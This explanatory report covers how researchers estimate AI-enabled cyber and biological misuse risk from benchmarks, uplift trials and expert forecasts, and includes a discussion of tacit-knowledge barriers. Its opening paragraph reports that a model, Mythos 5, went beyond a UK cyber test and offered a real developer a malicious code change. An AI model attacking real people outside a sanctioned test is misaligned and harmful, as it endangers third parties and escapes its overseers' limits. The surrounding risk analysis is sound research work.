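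During an AISI test, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model offered one developer a malicious code change, which the developer rejected. AISI has found no resulting harm. The attack failed because the developer made a sensible decision, and AISI's ranges leave out this kind of obstacle.

AISI has since searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. Dividing incidents by tests would not give an attack success rate, because most of the tests were never aimed at a real company. The incidents do show that skills from a test environment can work outside it. They also led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk from misaligned models to "low" in August 2026, because models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

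### Attacks by people using AI

The number of targets is known for only a few observed attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, so the success rate describes the whole operation, not the model alone. The case also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the organisations the same group would have breached without AI.

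Most later evidence is incident counts, without the number of attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. These figures show how serious the reported attacks were, but they can't show how often attacks succeed, because many failed attempts go unnoticed or unreported.

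In November 2026, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen noticeably since September. Attackers were using autonomous tools designed for security testing, and some of them had broken into organisations or disrupted their services. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined these tools with cheap open-weight models or with access to other models from illegal resellers.

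The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. They did not depend on known, unpatched flaws, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Most exploited simple weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has also warned that attackers are using AI security-testing tools to work at unprecedented speed. Richard Horne, who leads the NCSC, had already said when presenting its annual review that AI had not created new ways to attack but had changed the scale and pace at which attackers can find and use old weaknesses, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

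#### How anyone knows that AI was involved

A victim can usually see what an intruder did, but not whether a person or a model decided to do it. Speed is a clue, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. Companies that sell access to models can check their records, which is how Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail. No such central record exists when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Defenders also test their own networks with the same tools attackers use, so traces of one do not prove an attack.

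Early reports can overstate AI's role. F5 (2026) describes a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish, but less autonomously than first reported.

Even when AI was clearly involved, it may not have caused the attack. The increase in incidents in autumn 2026 coincided with the release of free autonomous testing tools. Better tools, better models and more attackers could each explain part of the increase, and the incident counts do not show how much each contributed.

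### Would exercise scores have predicted this?

The scores would have predicted some of it. By mid-2026, cheap open-weight models could do many of the exercises that had recently required the best models. At advertised prices, tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. Someone with those figures could reasonably have expected simple attacks to become cheaper and more common. But that prediction would have come from the cost of solving easy tasks, not from the highest score on hard ones.

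The most striking results of 2026 were for finding unknown flaws and writing difficult exploits, but the attacks seen by the NCSC required neither. Many attackers also did not have the models with the highest scores. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI put extra safeguards on Astra.

A pass rate also doesn't measure how many targets an attacker will try. Suppose a criminal working by hand tries 100 organisations a month and gets into 2% of them, or two. With an automated tool, the same criminal tries 10,000 and gets into 0.5%, or 50. The number of breaches is 25 times as high even though the success rate has fallen by three-quarters. Murray and colleagues allow for this by having experts use Cybench scores to estimate the number of attempts as well as the chance of success.

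The scores would not have predicted the timing either. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks, but its release in spring 2026 did not lead to a catastrophe, as sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out. The rise that the NCSC reported began months later.

The finding that attacks were not novel may partly reflect what defenders can detect. An organisation is more likely to notice thousands of rapid, simple attempts to break in than one quiet intrusion through an unknown flaw. If AI had also made such quiet intrusions more common, the increase would take longer to appear in the NCSC's reports.

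## Methods for estimating the conversion from one stage to the next

Researchers can estimate a conversion rate by counting how many attempts pass a stage, but this works poorly when successes are rare. Where nobody can run the attempts, as with most stages of a real attack, they ask experts to judge the rate instead. Expert judgments are hard to check, but 77 people recorded forecasts of the Active Site laboratory trial's result before it was reported, so those forecasts can be compared with the result.

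### Counting successes

If 12 of 60 people pass a stage, the estimated conversion rate is 20%, but another 60 people might easily do better or worse. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be through chance. Hong and colleagues used Wilson's method to calculate intervals for the success rates in the Active Site trial. For a group of n people, it keeps every possible true rate, p, for which:

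|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true rate is p, the square root is the typical size of the chance error, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 times that error of p. In the trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI models completed the core tasks (95% interval 2.0% to 12.6%), as did 5 of 76 without them (2.8% to 14.5%).

A cruder method, common in textbooks, uses the observed rate instead of p under the square root. With no successes, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would rule out any chance of success even after only a few failures.

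A better approach after zero successes is to ask how high the true rate could be before so many failures in a row would be surprising. The chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives an upper limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It overestimates when there are very few attempts but is accurate when there are more.

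| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper limit | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 43% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 77 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra failed on all seven targets that Irregular expected to be hardest, and none of the 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote a protocol free of critical errors. The true success rates could still be as high as 35% and 22%, respectively. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, far more people than any laboratory trial has had.

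The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent and typical of the ones that matter. Three hundred failed runs against one simulated network would show that the model can't break into that network, but a different network might have an easier way in.

### Multiplying uncertain rates

The end-to-end success rate is the product of the conversion rates, so the error in each rate carries through to the total. For a rate based on a count, the error relative to the rate itself is roughly:

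(relative error)² ≈ 1 ÷ successes − 1 ÷ attempts

If the relative errors at different stages are independent, their squares add up to roughly the squared relative error of the whole estimate. Suppose researchers had measured each success rate in the invented project from earlier (80%, 50%, 60%, 20% and 30%) with 50 attempts. The fourth stage, with only 10 successes, would account for nearly half of the total squared error. The 95% interval for that stage would run from the estimate divided by about 1.7 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.7. For the whole project, the factor would be 2.2, giving an interval from 0.65% to 3.2% around the estimate of 1.44%.

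When errors in the estimated rates are independent, the uncertainty in their product grows fairly slowly because an overestimate at one stage tends to offset an underestimate at another. Errors with a common cause do not cancel in this way. If each of five rates could be off by a factor of 1.5, independent errors would make the product uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, but if all five were off by that much in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 7.6. This could happen if the volunteers were more capable than typical attackers, or if every test left out the defenders.

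Counting complete successes avoids multiplying the rates for each stage but requires more work. With 250 attempts at the whole project, researchers could expect only three or four successes, and the interval would run from the estimate divided by about 2.8 to the estimate multiplied by about 2.8. Testing the stages separately would take the same number of attempts, each much shorter, and give a narrower interval, as long as the people tested at a late stage resembled those who would get that far.

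### Getting more from a trial that few people finish

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so Hong and colleagues needed methods that also use partial progress. One was ordinal regression, which scores each person by the furthest step they reached, from 0 for never starting to 5 or 7 for full success, depending on the task. It then estimates a single odds ratio for the effect of AI access, assuming that access changes the odds of reaching each step by the same factor.

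The table shows an invented example in which access multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Step | Reached without AI | Reached with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 86% |
| Second | 50% | 60% |
| Third | 20% | 27% |
| Last | 5% | 7% |

A trial with 150 people could not reliably detect a difference between completion rates of 5% and 7%. However, most participants provide some information about the earlier steps, which the regression also uses to estimate the effect on the last step. This helps only if the odds ratio is roughly constant across steps, which is doubtful for cloning, where the group with AI models lost its lead at the last step. The regression is therefore better evidence that AI models help people make progress than that they help people finish.

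Hierarchical pooling combines results from different tasks. It moves each task's estimate towards the average for all tasks, and moves it furthest when the task has little data:

pooled estimate = average + w × (task's own estimate − average)

w = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance of the error in the task's own estimate)

Suppose the average uplift is 5 percentage points, true uplift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one task shows an uplift of 25 points. If the standard error of that result is 20 points, its weight w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate for the task is 9 points. If the standard error is 5 points, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 21 points.

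Pooling prevents people from reading too much into one surprising result, but it can also hide a real bottleneck. Cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse, and pooling makes the models look more helpful on it than the raw result does. But the models often gave wrong advice about cloning, which suggests that the task may really have differed from the others.

Hong and colleagues compared several versions of their statistical model by how well each would predict results left out of the data. Allowing for differences in skill between participants improved the score from −363 to −309 (closer to zero is better). Pooling across tasks improved it only from −311 to −309. The data therefore provide strong evidence that some participants were generally better than others, but little evidence on whether the tasks were similar enough to pool.

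### Asking experts what a score means

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to convert benchmark scores into probabilities by asking experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described a cybercrime group that uses deceptive emails to get into a large American company in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked the experts only about the step of the attack in which the group creates malicious software and gets it to work on the company's systems.

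The experts had to assume that the group had a 25% chance of success without an AI model, a figure that professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They then saw five exercises from the hacking benchmark Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest one its AI model could solve.

The workshop took two hours and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts made their own estimates, discussed them in small groups and then revised them. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. One expert's estimate for the easiest exercise fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

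The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that saturated Cybench. If the other steps stayed the same, such a model would therefore make the whole attack 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

The second range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. The table shows their average final estimates for four of the exercises, calculated from the published individual answers.

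| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malicious software involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For the 244-minute exercise, the three remaining members of Group A gave 55% or 60%, and the two in Group B gave 33%. The average of the five is 48%, although no one gave an estimate between 33% and 55%. Discussion brought the members of each group closer to agreement, but the groups discussed the exercises separately.

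With so few experts, the result depends heavily on who took part. The experts also saw the exercises in increasing order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. They asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some based their answers on different assumptions.

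Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its practical meaning the inference gap. They argue that more exercises of the same kind will not close it, and they recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example through uplift trials. Since the pilot, Claude Mythos Preview has essentially saturated Cybench, so the highest estimates now apply to an existing model. But nobody has measured how often a crime group succeeds with it, so it is unclear which group of experts was closer.

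### A model of nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI later extended this approach to nine complete attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 tactics that includes getting into a network, moving between machines and removing data. They generally included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They estimated each included tactic's success rate without AI using incident data, case studies and a review by a cybersecurity expert.

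To estimate the effect of AI, the study linked each step to either Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The study also linked the benchmarks to the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

Human experts estimated these links for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer alone, discuss one another's answers and then answer again. For each factor and each of five levels of benchmark difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert gave about 50 of these sets of figures per round. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as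 five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

#### From separate estimates to a total

The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on others. The benchmark score affects every factor, and the success rate at each step applies only if the step before succeeded. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Repeating this many times shows how likely losses of different sizes are. Each repetition uses a single expert's values because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may also be pessimistic about others.

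Simply multiplying the best guesses would usually give the wrong average, because many of the ranges are lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model uses a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

If a factor's lowest value is 1, its best guess 2 and its highest value 15, its mean is 4, twice the best guess. For two such independent factors, the product of the best guesses is 4, but the mean of the product is 16.

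#### What the model found

With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which partly explains the decreases.

The rest seems to come from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for the risk without AI. In the example above, lowering the highest value from 15 to 4 reduces the mean from 4 to about 2.2, so risk would appear to fall by almost half even though the best guess had not changed.

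Only one scenario had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of success rates at individual steps were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. When all the factors were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

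Both kinds of expert made errors. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable model, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should perhaps have been less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine.

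The choice of benchmark is another problem. Phishing had the largest estimated increase, but it relies on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The model also assumes that defenders do not adapt, and it has little data on failed attacks.

Murray and colleagues recommend using the model to compare scenarios and to find where experts disagree, rather than relying on its exact figures. The model is well suited to finding disagreements because someone who doubts the total can see which number to dispute. Its comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because they depend mainly on simulated experts who did not treat all the scenarios consistently.

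In their paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues suggest checking such models against real-world outcomes. If a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage but annual losses did not rise, its builders would have to review it. This check works only for large effects, because loss figures are incomplete and can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How well did forecasters predict the laboratory trial?

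The Active Site trial offered a more direct test of expert judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The table shows their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

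| | Without AI models | With AI models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecasters mainly overestimated how much the models would help. Their overall forecast of 12% for novices without models fell within the result's confidence interval, which extends to 14.5%. For novices with models, the interval ends at 12.6%, so the overall forecast of 27% was too high, as was even the superforecasters' 16%.

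Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away despite knowing the laboratory work best. But the virologists' median forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closer to the actual ratio than the doubling that superforecasters predicted. The groups' ranking therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to predict success rates or uplift.

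The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. None of the differences between them was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasts. Both success rates were low, so forecasters who tend to give low numbers would have looked accurate without any special insight. It would take several trials, some with high success rates, to distinguish them from skilled forecasters.

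Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also overestimate, on average, the effects of social science treatments. That might justify adjusting predictions of uplift downward, but one laboratory trial is not enough to determine by how much.

After learning the results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, so the forecasters mostly agreed with one another, but the result of a new trial could fall well outside that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a group of 77 people could easily produce between 2 and 10 successes, or about 3% to 13%.

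### From a laboratory result to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of the final outcome, a disease outbreak in 2028 that people cause deliberately or by accident and that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

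Sixty-five forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also became more alike, but some of the agreement may have come from copying, because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

The forecasters then considered hypothetical results from a future trial. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with models, it rose to 1.3%.

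These figures lie close to a straight line:

outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × share of novices who succeed with models

If 5%, 25% or 50% of novices succeed, the formula gives a risk of 0.3%, 0.7% or 1.2%, respectively. This would imply that about two-thirds of the starting risk does not depend on novices' laboratory skills, which may be because the definition includes accidents and attacks by people who already have those skills. Nobody asked the forecasters to reason this way, but the formula shows how a fivefold increase at one stage can only roughly double the final risk.

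Righetti estimates a larger relative increase, using a staged model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. If a trial showed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and AI also helped with planning an attack, he estimates that the annual risk would rise about sevenfold. His reviewers' estimates imply a sixfold rise. But his model starts from a lower risk because it leaves out accidents and larger groups, so the absolute increases are closer, at 0.9 percentage points for Righetti, 0.5 for his reviewers and 0.4 for the forecasters who imagined a fivefold uplift. Righetti equates his figure with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion of damage, the level OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as severe harm.

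#### Going directly from a benchmark to an outbreak

An earlier study linked a benchmark to outbreak risk without a laboratory trial in between. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters (results summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

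Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, before the study came out. Forecasters thus underestimated progress on a biology benchmark and overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory, so relying on them for both steps would have produced errors in opposite directions.

The same experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This is slightly lower than their median for a high score on the virology test, although non-experts making the virus would be much more direct evidence of danger. The difference is small enough that the order may not mean much, but the experts should have given a much higher estimate for making the virus if they thought many people with a good written answer would still fail to produce a working virus.

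The figure may be high partly because a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of its condition. If AI matched leading virologists by early 2026, AI progress in general would also be faster, and experts may have raised their estimates for that reason too.

Forecasters also do not seem to have applied the 1.5% estimate once its condition was met. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk was still 0.3% before anyone saw the trial's results, although o3 had already matched the virologists. That survey had different participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards by then. Even so, the fivefold increase in the first study looks more like a reaction to a surprising hypothetical than a stable conversion factor.

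In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the experts estimated that protections against misuse of AI models and legally required screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. An estimate of the risk from a given score therefore needs to specify which safeguards it assumes.

### Using trials to calibrate benchmarks

Trials and benchmarks cost similar amounts to create. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the costs of the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark at little extra cost, but it becomes much less useful once models outperform experts, which now often happens within months.

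The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. Reliably detecting a doubling in the odds of success would take about 880 participants, which would cost nearly $11 million at that rate. The actual total would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed.

Righetti, who helped run the trial, argues in his post for METR that skilled staff are scarcer than money. Preparing the trial meant designing and testing laboratory tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. He proposes running large trials about twice a year, and more often later, either funded jointly by AI companies or run by government institutes. Developers would still run benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks reliably predict practical uplift.

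Regular trials would be valuable but would take years to produce a reliable conversion from scores to uplift. Two trials a year with one model each would provide six pairs of scores and uplift results after three years. If the correlation were 0.8, its 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.98. Testing three models in each trial would provide 18 pairs and narrow the interval to between 0.53 and 0.92, ignoring the error in each trial's result.

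Each model added to a trial needs its own group of participants if researchers want to measure its effect separately, though Righetti says adding a model is straightforward. Dividing 153 people among three models and a comparison group would leave about 38 in each, and a 5% success rate would then mean about two people. In the 2025 trial, participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so its result can't be matched to any single model's benchmark score.

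A conversion based on past trials would also be least reliable for new models, which matter most, because they usually score higher than the models already tested and developers would have to extrapolate. If uplift rose sharply above a certain score, trials with weaker models would not reveal it. Trials could more easily detect that a benchmark had stopped being useful, for instance if scores kept rising while practical results stayed the same. Recording participants' progress through each step would help, because it gives some information even when few of them finish.

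Trials may also understate what a model can do in the real world, for example because other companies may take months to build tools that make it more helpful. A benchmark calibrated against such trials would have the same bias. Righetti therefore treats trials as one kind of evidence among several, and recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

The proposal also depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a model that people can use only through its developer, the developer can tighten the safeguards. Righetti accepts that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. He does not extend this to irreversible releases, such as models whose weights anyone can download, or to cases where the possible harm before the next trial would be too great. For those models,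 developers would need the evidence before release, when they usually have only days or weeks.

Novices are also only one group of possible users. To find out whether AI helps expert teams develop new weapons, researchers would have to recruit specialists, decide what counts as success in original research, and manage more dangerous information. Righetti thinks such trials are possible and that pilot studies should begin now. Until researchers run these trials, a benchmark calibrated on novices would give little indication of how much the same model helps experts.

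## Where staged models fail for AI capabilities

The methods in the previous section treat an attack as a fixed series of stages, each with a success rate that researchers can measure once and reuse. AI misuse may not fit this description because the list of stages may be incomplete, machines may take over some of the work, and the models and their users keep changing. Some of these problems make an early test overstate the danger and others make it understate it, so no single correction will fix them all.

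### Stages missing from the tests

Multiplying success rates gives the chance of completing an attack only if every stage is included. The Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also made some tasks, particularly cloning, easier than they would be in practice.

No stage can have a success rate above 100%, so leaving one out can only make the chance of finishing look too high. The effect on uplift is less predictable because it depends on whether the model helps with the missing stage. Suppose a model doubles the combined success rate of the tested stages. If it doesn't help with the missing stage, the overall success rate also doubles, though from a lower starting point. But if it raises the missing stage's success rate from 20% to 40%, the overall rate quadruples, and the test understates the relative increase.

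In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI describes obstacles that don't arise when staff provide a working laboratory. Equipment breaks or drifts out of adjustment, and someone working in secret can't call a technician. Opening a sample to check it may contaminate it, but skipping the check may leave a mistake undiscovered until several steps later.

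Avoiding detection is hard to treat as a stage at all, because an attacker has to keep doing it for as long as the project lasts:

chance of staying undetected = (1 − monthly chance of detection)^(number of months)

Tests that record only whether people succeed understate the danger because they don't measure how a model lowers the risk of detection by saving time. Someone who faces a 5% chance of detection each month and needs two years has a 29% chance of staying undetected. If a model cut the work to one year, that chance would rise to 54%, even if the success rate at every stage stayed the same.

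Tests also leave out the decision to attack. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals to argue that biological attacks are rare partly because biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and a bomb or a cyberattack is usually cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI makes these alternatives easier too. If AI doubled the success rate of biological attacks but half the people who would have tried one chose a cyberattack instead, the expected number of successful biological attacks would not change. Olvera also warns that new kinds of attacker could appear, for example after a large economic upheaval. A staged model that keeps the number of attackers fixed could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

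### How hard is it to learn laboratory skills?

The main dispute about what written tests leave out is over tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, considers it the main barrier. She argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that even detailed instructions contain only what their writers could put into words.

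Her main example is an anthrax weapon that the Soviet Union designed in Russia and wanted to produce at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff at Stepnogorsk had detailed instructions and samples, but production still took five years. Scientists from the Russian facility had to work alongside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three years of further experiments.

Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes between individual knowledge, a team's shared knowledge, and knowledge built into how an organisation works. No one person can have all of it, and much of a team's knowledge disappears when the team breaks up. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that leading smallpox specialists at Vector, another Soviet facility, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Former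 American weapons scientists told her that their programme had needed about two decades.

Olvera makes a similar case about individual skill in *Tacit Knowledge*. Biologists learn through a kind of apprenticeship, failing repeatedly alongside someone more experienced. Even pipetting, the routine task of moving small amounts of liquid, can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists, but it harmed no one when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop.

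In the RAND report *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue instead that safety assessments should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist without scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from the internet, and built a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the report, they consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques for working with animal viruses.

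Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about making a virus and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance. They propose breaking tacit knowledge into separate abilities that a model might be able to explain, and building benchmarks to test whether it can. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to such definitions because they cover only knowledge that people can put into words.

The bomb is weak evidence about how often such projects succeed, since one successful attacker doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Biology also has difficulties that chemistry doesn't. Olvera notes that a trace of chemical contamination usually stays a trace, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours. The conversations with the models are evidence about the quality of the instructions, but the dispute is mostly about whether a novice could follow them.

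SecureBio joined the dispute in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak. They accept that some laboratory skills take years to learn, but argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for very different skills, and that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic ones. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
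|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students, including some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, each year. These figures show that many people can learn basic skills. But most of these students had teachers and equipment, so the figures are less informative about someone working alone.

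The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants any laboratory techniques. Even without AI models, most passed the pipetting test and more than half succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, which fits SecureBio's estimates. However, the pipetting test used a dye, which rough handling can't damage, so it didn't test the feel for fragile materials that Olvera describes. Far fewer people succeeded at cloning and virus production, although many of the cloning failures in the group with AI models followed a wrong choice of DNA or method rather than poor technique.

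Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker needs to achieve. The Soviet and American programmes sought working weapons, which required mass production, storage and release as well as laboratory work. SecureBio considers the simplest route to any dangerous outcome. Neither the history of state programmes nor the number of biology students shows how often an untrained person could complete that route alone.

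A high score on a written test overstates the danger if Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera are right that the model can't supply the missing skill. But even a laboratory trial may understate the danger if SecureBio is right. Participants in the Active Site trial averaged 37 sessions, or about 150 hours, and a determined person could practise for much longer.

### When machines do the laboratory work

A success rate measured on novices applies only if a novice does the work. In three recent projects, AI systems and robots did some of the work, but people still had important roles in each.

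| Project | What AI and robots did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Bio, cloning | GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure and used the results to propose more | Did the experiments, measured the results and uploaded them |
| Ginkgo, protein production | GPT-5 designed experiments and interpreted the data, and robots did the experiments | Chose the goal, built the automated laboratory and set up checks on the designs |
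| AutoDNA, work with DNA | AI agents planned experiments and operated the instruments | Built the laboratory, prepared and restocked supplies, fixed some failures and interpreted some results |

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 made a standard cloning procedure 79 times as efficient, meaning that the same amount of DNA produced 79 times as many correct copies. People gave the model no scientific guidance.

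Novices in the Active Site trial had access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks, yet only 16% of the model group succeeded at cloning. Red Queen Bio's task was different because it started with a procedure that already worked. But its scientists could also carry out whatever GPT-5 suggested, which many of the novices could not do.

The project also includes a small example of an early test overstating later results. The scientists first tested each proposed change to how the DNA was joined only once. When they retested the best eight more thoroughly, many had smaller effects. Picking the highest of many single measurements favours those that were high by chance.

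Red Queen Bio also tested a robot that could follow instructions in ordinary language. The robot got 2.13 times as many bacterial colonies with one of the improved procedures as with the standard one, close to the 2.39 times that people got. But with either procedure, it produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. The robot could therefore show which procedure was better, but someone relying on it to make a certain amount of the product might still have failed.

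In a later project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, which scientists operate remotely through software. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 reactions for making protein without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram fell by 40% compared with the best previous method, while the yield rose by 27%. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that AI was not responsible for all the improvement.

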